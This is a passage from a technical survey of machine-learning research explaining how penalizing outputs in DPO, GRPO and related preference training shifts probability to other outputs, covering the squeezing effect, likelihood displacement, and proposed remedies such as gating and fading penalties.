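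In GRPO, the advantages within a group sum to zero. If each complete response has its own logit, the ordinary update changes the logit of an unsampled response $j$ by $-p_j$ times the step size times this sum, so the logit stays the same. The probabilities of all unsampled responses therefore rise or fall by the same factor, as in proportional redistribution. To first order, they rise if the penalized responses in the group were, on average, more probable than the rewarded ones. This result assumes a first step without clipping or a KL term, and it ignores the tokens and network weights that real responses share.

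### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland asked where the probability goes when every response they track becomes less likely. They analyzed a classifier with fixed features and a trainable last layer, which produces the logits. For a single input, a negative update to this classifier changes the logits exactly as the ordinary softmax gradient does. The constant $a$ is then the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. They call the result the squeezing effect and describe it with two guarantees and three trends:

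| Statement | Counterpart in the formula |
|---|---|
| Guarantee: the penalized output becomes less likely. | $1 - 2p_y + C$ is always positive, because it equals $(1-p_y)^2$ plus the squares of the other probabilities. |
| Guarantee: the likeliest other output, with probability $p_*$, becomes likelier. | $C$ is at most $p_y^2 + p_*(1-p_y)$, which is less than $p_y + p_*$. |
| Trend: likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose. | The change increases with $p_j$ and is negative below $C - p_y$. |
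| Trend: a more peaked distribution squeezes more. | When another output dominates, $C$ is close to 1, and nearly everything else falls below the threshold. |
| Trend: a less likely penalized output makes squeezing worse. | A smaller $p_y$ raises the threshold $C - p_y$. |

Ren and Sutherland prove the two guarantees for steps of any size. As part of the second, they also claim that the removed probability goes "largely" to the most likely other output, but they prove only that this output gains probability. How much it gains depends on the distribution. If all outputs are equally likely, they show that the removed probability is divided evenly among the rest.

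They present the first trend as a general tendency without a guarantee, but part of it holds exactly. After one step, the probability of an unpenalized output is its old value times $e^{a p_j}$, divided by a number that is the same for all outputs. The probability of a likelier unpenalized output is therefore always multiplied by at least as large a factor as that of a less likely one, whatever the step size. The probability above which an output gains does depend on the step size. It is never below $C - p_y$, and for large steps it can be much higher. In the five-output example with $a = 5$ instead of 0.1, penalizing even the most likely output lowers the rarest output's probability by 15 percent. This fits Ren and Sutherland's remark that higher learning rates and longer feature vectors strengthen the effect.

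With the other quantities held fixed, the formula implies that the likeliest other output rises less when the penalized output is less likely, the opposite of the third trend Ren and Sutherland describe. In the example, the first output gains 4.2 percent when the second is penalized, 2.7 percent when the third is, and 1.7 percent when the rarest is. However, its gain is larger relative to the penalized output's loss when the penalized output is less likely. When the rarest output is penalized, the first output gains about 70 times the probability that the rarest one loses, and almost all of that gain comes from unpenalized outputs.

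Ren and Sutherland simulated a classifier with 50 classes. When all classes had a probability of about 0.02, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the others. They then gave classes 5 to 11 high probabilities. Penalizing class 11, the most likely one, mainly raised the probabilities of classes 6, 9 and 10. Penalizing class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001, made class 11 much more likely and all the others less likely, including classes 6, 9 and 10. The contrast was stronger with 1,000 classes.

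*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports reproducing these cases, but when the penalty fell on an unlikely class, the largest change was about 0.000003. The two results are compatible because a top class that already has nearly all the probability can gain only the little that the other classes still have. Squeezing can lower the log-probabilities of many outputs while moving very little probability in total.

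Repeating a penalty can turn a gain for rare outputs into a loss. Suppose a trainer repeatedly penalizes the first of the five outputs, with $a = 0.5$. After three steps, the rarest output has risen from 0.00100 to 0.00116. By then the penalized output has fallen to 0.34, below the current collision probability of 0.35, and the second output has become the most likely. The rarest output loses probability from the fourth step on, returning to 0.00100 after five steps and falling to 0.00082 after six. Under proportional redistribution, it would have gained at every step. Off-policy training can penalize the same output repeatedly in this way. The main measurements of squeezing come from language models trained with DPO.

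Training can also spread probability deliberately, with a bonus for high entropy. Zhu and colleagues show that the gradient of such a bonus lowers the logits of tokens that are more likely than a certain average and raises those of less likely ones. Because this depends on how likely a token is and not on whether it is correct, the bonus can make an implausible token more likely and a correct one less likely. A negative update, by contrast, largely preserves the relative order of the remaining outputs' probabilities and often widens the differences between them.

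### Logits, probabilities and their gradients

The word "proportional" describes different rules depending on whether it refers to probabilities or logits. Under proportional redistribution, each output's gain in probability is proportional to the probability it already has, because the other logits do not move. Under the ordinary gradient, each output's gain in logit is proportional to its probability, so the most likely outputs grow by larger factors than the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the logit sense in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, where they call the logit update "strictly proportional" to the current probability and contrast it with "linear redistribution". An output can become less likely even when its logit rises. In the example, penalizing the third output raises the second one's logit by 0.025 but makes the second output 0.8 percent less likely.

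Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, try to prove the squeezing effect by lowering only the penalized logit. They correctly find that this divides each remaining probability by $1 + p_y(e^{\eta}-1)$, where $\eta$ is the negative change in the logit. Since $e^{\eta}$ is less than 1, the divisor is less than 1, and all the remaining probabilities rise. Huo and colleagues make a sign error and conclude that they fall, then repeat the error in their argument for complete responses. Lowering only the penalized logit cannot produce squeezing, which requires the other logits to change by different amounts.

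A second confusion is between the gradient of the probability $p_y$ and the gradient of $\log p_y$. The first equals $p_y$ times the second. If the update used the gradient of $p_y$, the other logits would rise by $a\,p_y p_j$, and a penalty on an output with a probability of 0.001 would have a thousandth of the effect it has with the gradient of $\log p_y$. Wang and colleagues derive their logit update from the gradient of the probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does the same in one of its proofs but uses the gradient of the logarithm elsewhere.

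For the first step after sampling, the gradient of the log-probability gives the correct size of the update. Peng and colleagues' proof treats the denominator of GRPO's probability ratio as a constant and omits it, which leaves a factor of $p_y$ in the gradient. But at the first step the denominator equals $p_y$ and cancels this factor, so a low $p_y$ does not scale down the effect of a single penalty on the logits. The factor returns only in the average over on-policy samples, because the model samples the token with probability $p_y$.

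Neither confusion changes which outputs gain and which lose under the ordinary gradient, since the extra factor $p_y$ only changes the size of the step. But the factor makes penalties on unlikely tokens look almost harmless. Without it, penalizing the rarest output in the example lowers the fourth one by 3.8 percent, more than penalizing any of its other competitors would.

A large change in log-probability can be a tiny change in probability. Zhang and colleagues show that, to first order, the penalized output's probability falls by between one and two times $a\,p_y(1-p_y)^2$, which is small when $p_y$ is close to 0 or 1. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token. A token has a negative advantage if the student assigns it a higher probability than the teacher does. After one training step, unlikely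 tokens showed large changes in log-probability but small changes in probability. The changes in probability were largest for tokens of intermediate probability. If the student assigns almost no probability to the teacher's preferred token, penalizing the token the student sampled does little to raise the preferred token's probability.

### When a few outputs hold nearly all the probability

At many positions in a text, several tokens are plausible and the rest of the vocabulary is very unlikely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) proves that penalizing one of the plausible tokens at such a position moves the probability it loses almost entirely to the others. The proof assumes that $N$ tokens share a probability of $1-\epsilon$ about equally, that the remaining $\epsilon$ is small and spread thinly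 over the rest of the vocabulary, and that the penalized token is one of the $N$.

The result follows from the threshold formula, because each of the $N$ dominant tokens has probability $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and $C$ is slightly lower, at about $(1-\epsilon)^2/N$. The log-probabilities of the other dominant tokens rise by about $a(1-\epsilon^2)/N$, and those of the rare tokens by $a\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/N$. With four dominant tokens, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $a = 0.1$, each of the other dominant tokens gains 2.5 percent of its own probability and each rare token gains 0.05 percent. The three other dominant tokens together receive about 99.95 percent of the removed probability. Proportional redistribution would have given them 97.4 percent, so the two rules nearly agree in this case.

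RRV and colleagues use the proof to explain why it helps to train a model on several different correct solutions per problem before reinforcement learning. When one approach fails, a penalty shifts probability to the other approaches rather than to gibberish. In their experiments, this preparation improved results after reinforcement learning. For example, the share of MATH-500 benchmark problems with at least one right answer in 64 attempts rose by 2.85 percent. These scores fit the explanation, but they do not measure where the probability removed from penalized tokens went.

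The proof requires at least two dominant tokens. If the penalized token alone has probability $1-\epsilon$, all the other tokens are unlikely, and they must receive whatever probability it loses. *e3* (2025) proves that, in this case, penalizing a wrong token with high probability $p$ raises entropy by about $p^2$. The penalized token's probability then exceeds $C$, so rare tokens gain probability, including the correct one if it is rare.

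A single ordinary gradient step removes very little probability from a confident mistake, so the mistake changes slowly at first. RRV and colleagues show that the change scales with $\epsilon^2$. For a token with a probability of 0.99 and $a = 0.1$, the step removes between 0.00001 and 0.00002. Natural policy gradient would remove about 0.001, which is 50 to 100 times as much.

### From one softmax to a whole network

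The formulas so far assume that a step can move each logit independently. In a language model, the logits at every position depend on the same weights, so a penalty at one position also changes the probabilities at others. Zhang and colleagues found that when an update included only one token position, the sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its advantage, as the first guarantee requires. This happened less often as they included more positions, and in actual training it happened for only about half of the tokens.

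A few positions can dominate these side effects. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues compared the influence of 200 positions on one another. A single token, the one that ends a response, accounted for 32 percent of the total. The student assigned it a much higher probability than the teacher did, which gave it an advantage of about −22.5. Because positions share weights, influences this large can even make a penalized token more likely in the step that penalizes it.

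## Penalizing outputs the model would not have produced

Preference datasets often contain rejected responses that the model in training would almost never have sampled, because a person or another model wrote them. Off-policy training still penalizes these responses at nearly full strength, and squeezing is most widespread in this case. Suppose that at one position in a text the most likely token has a probability of 0.90, the second most likely has 0.08, and 200 others have 0.0001 each. A small penalty on one of the 200, with $a = 0.1$, lowers that token's probability by 18 percent, the second token's by 7 percent, and those of the other rare tokens by 8 percent. Only the most likely token becomes more likely, gaining about 400 times as much probability as the penalized token loses.

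Every long response has a tiny total probability, so the relevant measure is the probability of each token. A response from another source usually contains some tokens that the model would rarely choose in that context, and squeezing is strongest at those positions.

### What happened to the tracked responses

Ren and Sutherland first proposed in 2024 that this explains failures of off-policy DPO. They tracked the log-probabilities of many responses while training four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). The training data were 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two public collections of preference pairs.

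For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared responses that never occurred in training. These included ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses, unrelated English sentences, and the words of the preferred response in random order.

For comparison, Ren and Sutherland first used supervised fine-tuning, which only raises the log-probability of given responses. The average log-probability of the preferred responses rose from −130 to −90. Rephrasings of these responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while the scrambled versions became less likely from the start. In their explanation, the features a response shares with the training text raise its probability, while the requirement that probabilities sum to one lowers it. Scrambled text shares too little with the training text for the first effect to outweigh the second.

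During DPO, every tracked response became less likely. Rejected responses fell faster than their rephrasings, and the rephrasings of rejected responses fell faster than those of preferred ones. Since training never used the rephrasings, these differences suggest that the penalty spread through shared features. But a penalty affects similar responses less than the penalized response itself, and Ren and Sutherland argue that this spread is not enough to explain why nearly all responses fell, or why they fell much faster than under supervised fine-tuning with similar settings. Any response that gained probability could not have done so by earning reward, because DPO on a fixed dataset never samples from the model.

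To find out what had gained probability, the researchers had the model predict each token of each preferred response from the preceding ones, and added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position. Within eight epochs (passes through the data), this sum rose from −113 to −63. For a 100-token response, that would mean the most likely token's typical probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

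This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more peaked, as expected from squeezing. However, the most likely tokens in this test do not form an answer that the model would write, because the test continues with the preferred response's token after each prediction, whatever the model predicted. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper peaks could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training, but the sum does not measure repetition.

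### Making rejected responses likely before penalizing them

If penalties do the most damage when they fall on improbable responses, making those responses more probable first should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses before ordinary DPO. The other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO. The sum for the most likely tokens dropped sharply when DPO began, because the rejected responses were now among the model's most likely outputs.

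They compared the resulting models with models that had received ordinary fine-tuning before the same DPO training. ChatGPT and Claude 3 judged the answers:

| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers. After DPO, both judges rated it better, although its advantage was much smaller in Claude 3's ratings.

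*Gradient-Gated DPO* later tested the remedy on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH and found that it solves only part of the problem. With the remedy, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 12.2 during DPO, compared with 11.9 without it. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6. A model can still give better answers despite these falls, since a win rate depends on what the model writes and not on its probability for one reference text.

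### Optimal solutions that abandon the training data

Squeezing concerns individual training steps. Two other works from 2024 examined which final models are optimal under the DPO loss. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyzed the case where no response appears in more than one pair in the dataset and the model has a separate parameter for every response.

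In such a dataset, each preferred response has won all of its recorded comparisons. The loss therefore keeps falling as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's grows, and it approaches zero only as that ratio goes to infinity. A model can achieve this by pushing the probability of every rejected response toward zero, as long as every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. The global optima thus include models that put almost all their probability on responses outside the dataset. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches an optimum but does not rule out any of these optima.

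To show how training could move toward such a solution, Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and draws every token independently from the same distribution. The log-probability of a response $y$ with $n$ tokens is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y) = c(y)\cdot\theta - n\log\sum_v e^{\theta_v}$$

where $c(y)$ counts how often each token occurs in $y$, and $\theta$ holds one logit per token. If the preferred and rejected responses have the same length, the last term cancels in the DPO loss. Every training step then moves the logits in the same direction, $c(y_w) - c(y_l)$. Tokens that occur equally often in both responses keep their logits, and the token with the largest surplus in the preferred response gains the most.

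Take a vocabulary of four words, all equally likely at the start, with "the cat sat" as the preferred response and "the cat ran" as the rejected one. Training raises the logit of "sat" and lowers that of "ran" by the same amount:

| | Start | Logit of "sat" at 0.69 | Logit of "sat" at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat" (preferred) | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.19% |
| "the cat ran" (rejected) | 1.6% | 0.55% | 0.0005% |
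| "sat sat sat" (not in the data) | 1.6% | 8.8% | 75% |
| DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.002 |

The loss falls throughout, but most of the probability ends up on a response that nobody wrote or judged. Fisch and colleagues prove that a sequence repeating the token with the largest surplus gains probability over other responses in this way. They also prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls with every step. That probability can still rise at first, as it does here, because it starts well below the bound.

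"Sat sat sat" gains probability because it shares a token with the preferred response, so the sum-to-one constraint alone does not explain the gain. A real language model can learn to write "sat" after "the cat" without also repeating it, because its probabilities depend on the preceding text. The example shows that DPO can reach such a solution in a very limited model, but not how often this happens in practice.

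As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues train the model to match the differences between a separate reward model's scores. These differences are finite, so a rejected response no longer needs zero probability at the optimum. They prove that this gives the right optimum when the training data cover every possible response. If the data cover only some responses, the new loss determines the ratios between their probabilities, but all of them can still lose probability together.

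### The dispute over uncovered responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an even smaller example. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two responses and zero to a third. The only training pair prefers the first response to the second. A model that assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, even though the reference model would never produce the third. PPO with a KL penalty cannot arrive at this model, because its optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model.

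They then trained small neural networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, using preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept them unlikely, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its KL penalty. Because all prompts and responses share the same network weights, the rise to 0.23 could come from the requirement that probabilities sum to one, from shared features, or from both.

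Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, dispute that the problem is general. They prove that if the reference model gives an uncovered response zero probability, DPO training leaves it at zero. Their proof treats the logits of different responses as practically independent. Under this assumption, a DPO step raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves all others unchanged. The probabilities of uncovered responses can then only rise or fall in proportion to their current values.

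Xu and colleagues are right that the loss permits the model that gives the third response a probability of 90 percent. But gradient training with separate logits would not reach that model from their starting point. It would raise the preferred response's probability toward 1 and leave the third response's at zero.

A starting probability of exactly zero is also a special case, since a softmax gives every response some probability. If each response has its own logit, an uncovered response gains probability as long as the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one, and loses probability after that. For example, if the preferred, rejected and uncovered responses start at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the uncovered one rises to 0.15 before it falls toward zero. The constraint that probabilities sum to one can therefore cause a temporary rise on its own, but with a single pair it does not lead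 to the extreme solutions.

This idealization also leaves out squeezing. At the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ, both updates act on the same softmax, and their effects on the logits of all other tokens cancel. From the next token on, the preceding text differs, so the reward and the penalty act on different distributions. The penalty can then squeeze the distributions along the rejected response without a matching reward to cancel the effect.

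Ma and colleagues also ran a larger toy experiment, with 20 prompts, 20 responses and preferences that declined gradually with distance from the best response. They hid some of the prompt–response combinations from training. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with none hidden, 3.98 with 20 percent hidden and 4.71 with 40 percent hidden, so hiding more combinations did not consistently lower the reward. They saw no clear problem with the hidden responses and suggest that the earlier result came from an extreme design, in which one response was best and all the others were equally bad.

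However, reward is an indirect test, because some of the hidden responses were good and a model could shift probability to them and still score well. The paper is also inconsistent about how DPO overestimates uncovered responses. Its introduction lists this overestimation among DPO's real weaknesses and attributes it to an imbalance between the updates to preferred and rejected responses, but its later analysis finds that DPO can overestimate uncovered responses less than a balanced loss would.

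Experiments on full language models show that a mismatch between the model and the data affects the results of training, but they do not establish where the probability goes. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of safety preferences, after which 55.4 percent of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning the model first on safe responses from the same dataset raised this to 71.8 percent. They then had this model generate its own responses, labeled them with a reward model and repeated DPO. The share of safe answers rose to 86.7 percent after one round and 99.9 percent after three, about the same as PPO's 99.5 percent, though PPO's answers were more helpful.

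Improving data quality by removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe also raised safety. But on-policy data did not help everywhere. DPO trained on a dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved none of a set of competitive programming problems and produced many meaningless snippets. Iterative DPO solved 3.2 percent and PPO solved 22.4 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for the model before preference training.

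### Measurements on other models

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1 percent of UltraFeedback and tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses. Under DPO, this total fell steadily, so the probability of all other responses must have risen.

However, the amount of probability involved is tiny. A response with a log-probability of −100 has a probability below $10^{-43}$, so almost all of the model's probability lies outside any given pair, both before and after training. The fall would matter more if it extended to the many similar responses the model might write instead. Cho and colleagues consider this likely but did not measure it. They also trained for an unusually long time, with a learning rate 100 times that of *Gradient-Gated DPO*.

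In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked one response outside the training pairs. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained the model on five correct and five incorrect ones. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. During DPO, the correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely. This is consistent with the prediction that the most likely output gains probability, although the evidence comes from a single prompt. The model itself had produced the rejected answers, so the effect is not limited to penalizing text from other sources.

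The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured how much DPO changed the log-probability of preferred responses in four models. On Anthropic-HH, this log-probability fell by 11.9 in Pythia-410M and by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, preferred responses became more likely in LLaMA-7B. Model size alone cannot explain the variation, since Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B both have about 7 billion parameters.

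*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the work to Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where negative updates quickly enlarge the model's errors. Its remedy is to compute each update after slightly perturbing the output layer. This discourages movement in those directions, and it improved DPO's results on several benchmarks. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but a preferred response can also lose probability for other reasons, such as sharing features with the rejected one.

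The 2024 findings therefore hold for some later models, but not for every combination of model and data. These studies tracked probabilities only in fairly small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

### Fading out the penalty

Another way to limit the damage is to weaken the penalty on a rejected response once it is improbable. Cho and colleagues do this by replacing the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the current model and the reference model:

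$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, so suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss only by a limited amount. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty starts at half its normal weight and falls to about 1 percent once the response is a hundred times less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability as long as every step lowers the loss. On a test of instruction following, the method scored 27.2 to DPO's 25.3 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 74.3 to 72.7 with the 7B version. Each result comes from a single run.

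This weight depends on how far a response has fallen, not on how likely it was to begin with. A rejected response that was improbable from the start therefore receives the same initial penalty as a likely one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses the current probability instead. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ summarizes the probabilities of the response's tokens. One version uses their geometric mean, with $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.10$. The penalty then has almost full weight when the mean is 0.20, half weight at 0.10, and 0.7 percent of its weight as the mean approaches zero. The other version looks at the least likely tenth of the tokens, which an average can hide, but it never reduces the penalty below about 44 percent. The table gives the changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH:

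| Training | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO, gate based on the mean | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| DPO, gate based on the least likely tokens | +1.30 | −3.86 |

The gap between preferred and rejected responses still grew, but by 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.5. With the gate, preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

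Some of this improvement comes from effects other than avoiding squeezing. At its lowest setting, the gate based on the mean weights the upward push on the preferred response about 150 times as heavily as the downward push on the rejected one, so training is close to supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses. The gate also makes the gap in the loss grow more slowly, which keeps the upward push strong for longer.

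The evidence that gating produces better answers is weaker. The gated models had win rates between 52.0 and 68.7 percent in all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. With so few prompts, a single win rate can easily be off by 9 points, and the 32 results are not independent.

### Stale samples in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can have the same problem with responses the model wrote itself. In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses with a recent copy of the model while others continue to update the model. By the time a response is used in an update, the current model may hardly ever produce it.

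Clipping in PPO and GRPO limits such penalties, but it requires the system to store the probability each token had when it was sampled and match it to the right version of the model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked in *ASymPO* whether training could remain stable without these stored probabilities.

Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B all collapsed when trained on 4,000 mathematics problems without the old probabilities or any other correction. Multiplying every penalty by 0.2 and leaving the rewards unchanged prevented the collapse. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the strength of the penalties determined whether the models collapsed.

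ASymPO adjusts the weight of each response by dividing its update by $S$, the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens under the current model. If the tokens' geometric mean probability is 0.5, $S$ is 0.69 and the update is multiplied by 1.44. If the mean is 0.01, $S$ is 4.6 and the factor is 0.22, so a penalty on this response has less than a sixth of the weight it would have at 0.5. This also prevented the collapse. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was close to that of GRPO with the old probabilities: 37.0 percent against 37.5 for the smaller Qwen3 model, 45.1 against 45.5 for the larger one, and 31.7 against 30.8 for Llama.

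Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to an imbalance in the loss. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but each is multiplied by $S$, so improbable penalized responses can dominate the total. This explanation is incomplete because training follows the gradient of the loss, not its value, and the gradient on a token's logit stays below a fixed maximum however improbable the token becomes. The damage may instead come from repeated penalties near this maximum, as in the off-policy collapse that Le Roux and colleagues observed. The experiments cannot show whether squeezing was involved, because they recorded rewards and accuracy but not which outputs gained the removed probability.

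## When the penalized output resembles others

A network's logits all depend on the same weights, so a penalty on one output also pushes down outputs that depend on those weights in a similar way. The removed probability then tends to go to outputs that differ from the penalized one, including some that were unlikely before.

### Three factors in one training step

Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a training step into three factors. Suppose the step trains the model on a token $y_u$ in a context $x_u$, where the context is the prompt plus the text written so far. In another context $x_o$, the log-probabilities of all tokens change, to first order, by

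$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$. For a penalty, $-G$ is the push that the ordinary softmax gradient gives these logits. $K$ converts this push into logit changes at $x_o$. $A$ then subtracts the probability-weighted average of those changes from each of them, which keeps the sum of the probabilities at one.

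Each entry of $K$ is the inner product of two gradients, one for a logit at $x_o$ and one for a logit at $x_u$, and measures how similar they are. The inner product is large when the gradients are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. Squeezing without shared features is the special case in which $K$ is diagonal, so a push on one logit changes only that logit.

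Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for similar-looking images of other digits, such as a 9, but hardly affects dissimilar ones. Penalizing that label on the same image would lower its probability for the similar images too. In language models, responses can be similar in this sense even when their meanings differ. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on different types of responses, training on one response written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probability of others, however much their content differed, perhaps because ChatGPT often reuses the same phrases.

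The formula covers a single training step. To apply it to a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative strength of these influences stays fairly stable. They checked this assumption for both the digit network and language models.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues studied preference pairs with similar responses. They call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

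In their simplest experiment, the model reads a statement and answers with a single token whether it would say such a thing. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten prompts per pair and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any stage of training, averaged over the runs:

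| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

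When the two tokens had opposite meanings, displacement was benign. In Llama-3-8B, for example, probability moved from "Yes" to "yes" and to versions with a leading space, which are separate tokens. All the catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings.

But the shift to the opposite answer was often brief. Five steps into training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three largest gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. With IPO, a variant of the DPO loss, "Yes" had gained 0.50 at step 25, and forms of "no" again took over by step 100. Whether OLMo-1B ended up with the wrong answer therefore depended on when training stopped. In Gemma-2B, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the top gainers after five steps in at most three of the ten runs.

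### Why the opposite answer can gain

The last layer of a language model computes each logit from two vectors. The network turns the context into a hidden vector $h$, each token $v$ has a vector $w_v$ of its own, and the logit is their inner product $w_v \cdot h$. For a pair of single tokens, the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two logits, $(w_{\text{preferred}} - w_{\text{rejected}}) \cdot h$. A training step therefore moves the hidden vector in the direction $w_{\text{preferred}} - w_{\text{rejected}}$. Through this movement, the logit of every token $v$ changes in proportion to

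$$w_v \cdot (w_{\text{preferred}} - w_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the vectors have two entries, the first for disagreement and the second for emphasis. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 0). The hidden vector starts at (1, −5), which favors disagreement without emphasis. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1), a direction with less emphasis but also less disagreement. Its inner product is −2 with "No", −4 with "Never" and +2 with "Yes". Training in this direction lowers the logit of "No", lowers that of "Never" twice as fast, and raises that of "Yes":

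| | Start | Hidden vector at (0, −6) | Hidden vector at (−0.5, −6.5) | Separate logits, same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 96.5% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 99.5% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 1.8% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 1.8% | 49.9% | 88.1% | 0.41% |
| DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column shows what would happen if each token had its own logit and training reached the same loss. "No" would gain probability and "Yes" would lose it.

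The features that the tokens share determine that "No" loses probability and that "Yes" is the token that gains it. The sum-to-one constraint alone cannot explain the experiment. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector stays fixed and only the token vectors change, the preferred token cannot lose probability when training uses small steps on a single pair. Squeezing cannot explain it either, because the effects of the reward and the penalty on the other logits cancel within one softmax. Training also did not reward "Yes".

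The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but real training updates them too. These updates raise the logit of "No", and their upward push on its log-probability grows as "No" becomes less likely. This may be one reason the shift to "Yes" reversed in longer runs.

Razin and colleagues also split the difference between the two token vectors into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer for all six pairs in the table. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, and the other part's was 0.16. Most of the movement in that model was therefore along features other than those of "No", so unrelated tokens could gain probability. The lengths alone are not enough to predict that "Yes" would be one of them.

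### A similarity score for complete responses

Longer responses have a hidden vector at every position. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred response tends to lose more probability when its hidden vectors have large inner products with those of the rejected response, and less when they have large inner products with one another. In the exact formula, each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Over 69 percent of these coefficients were positive on average in the models and datasets they examined, so they simplify the formula by setting all of them to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

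$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

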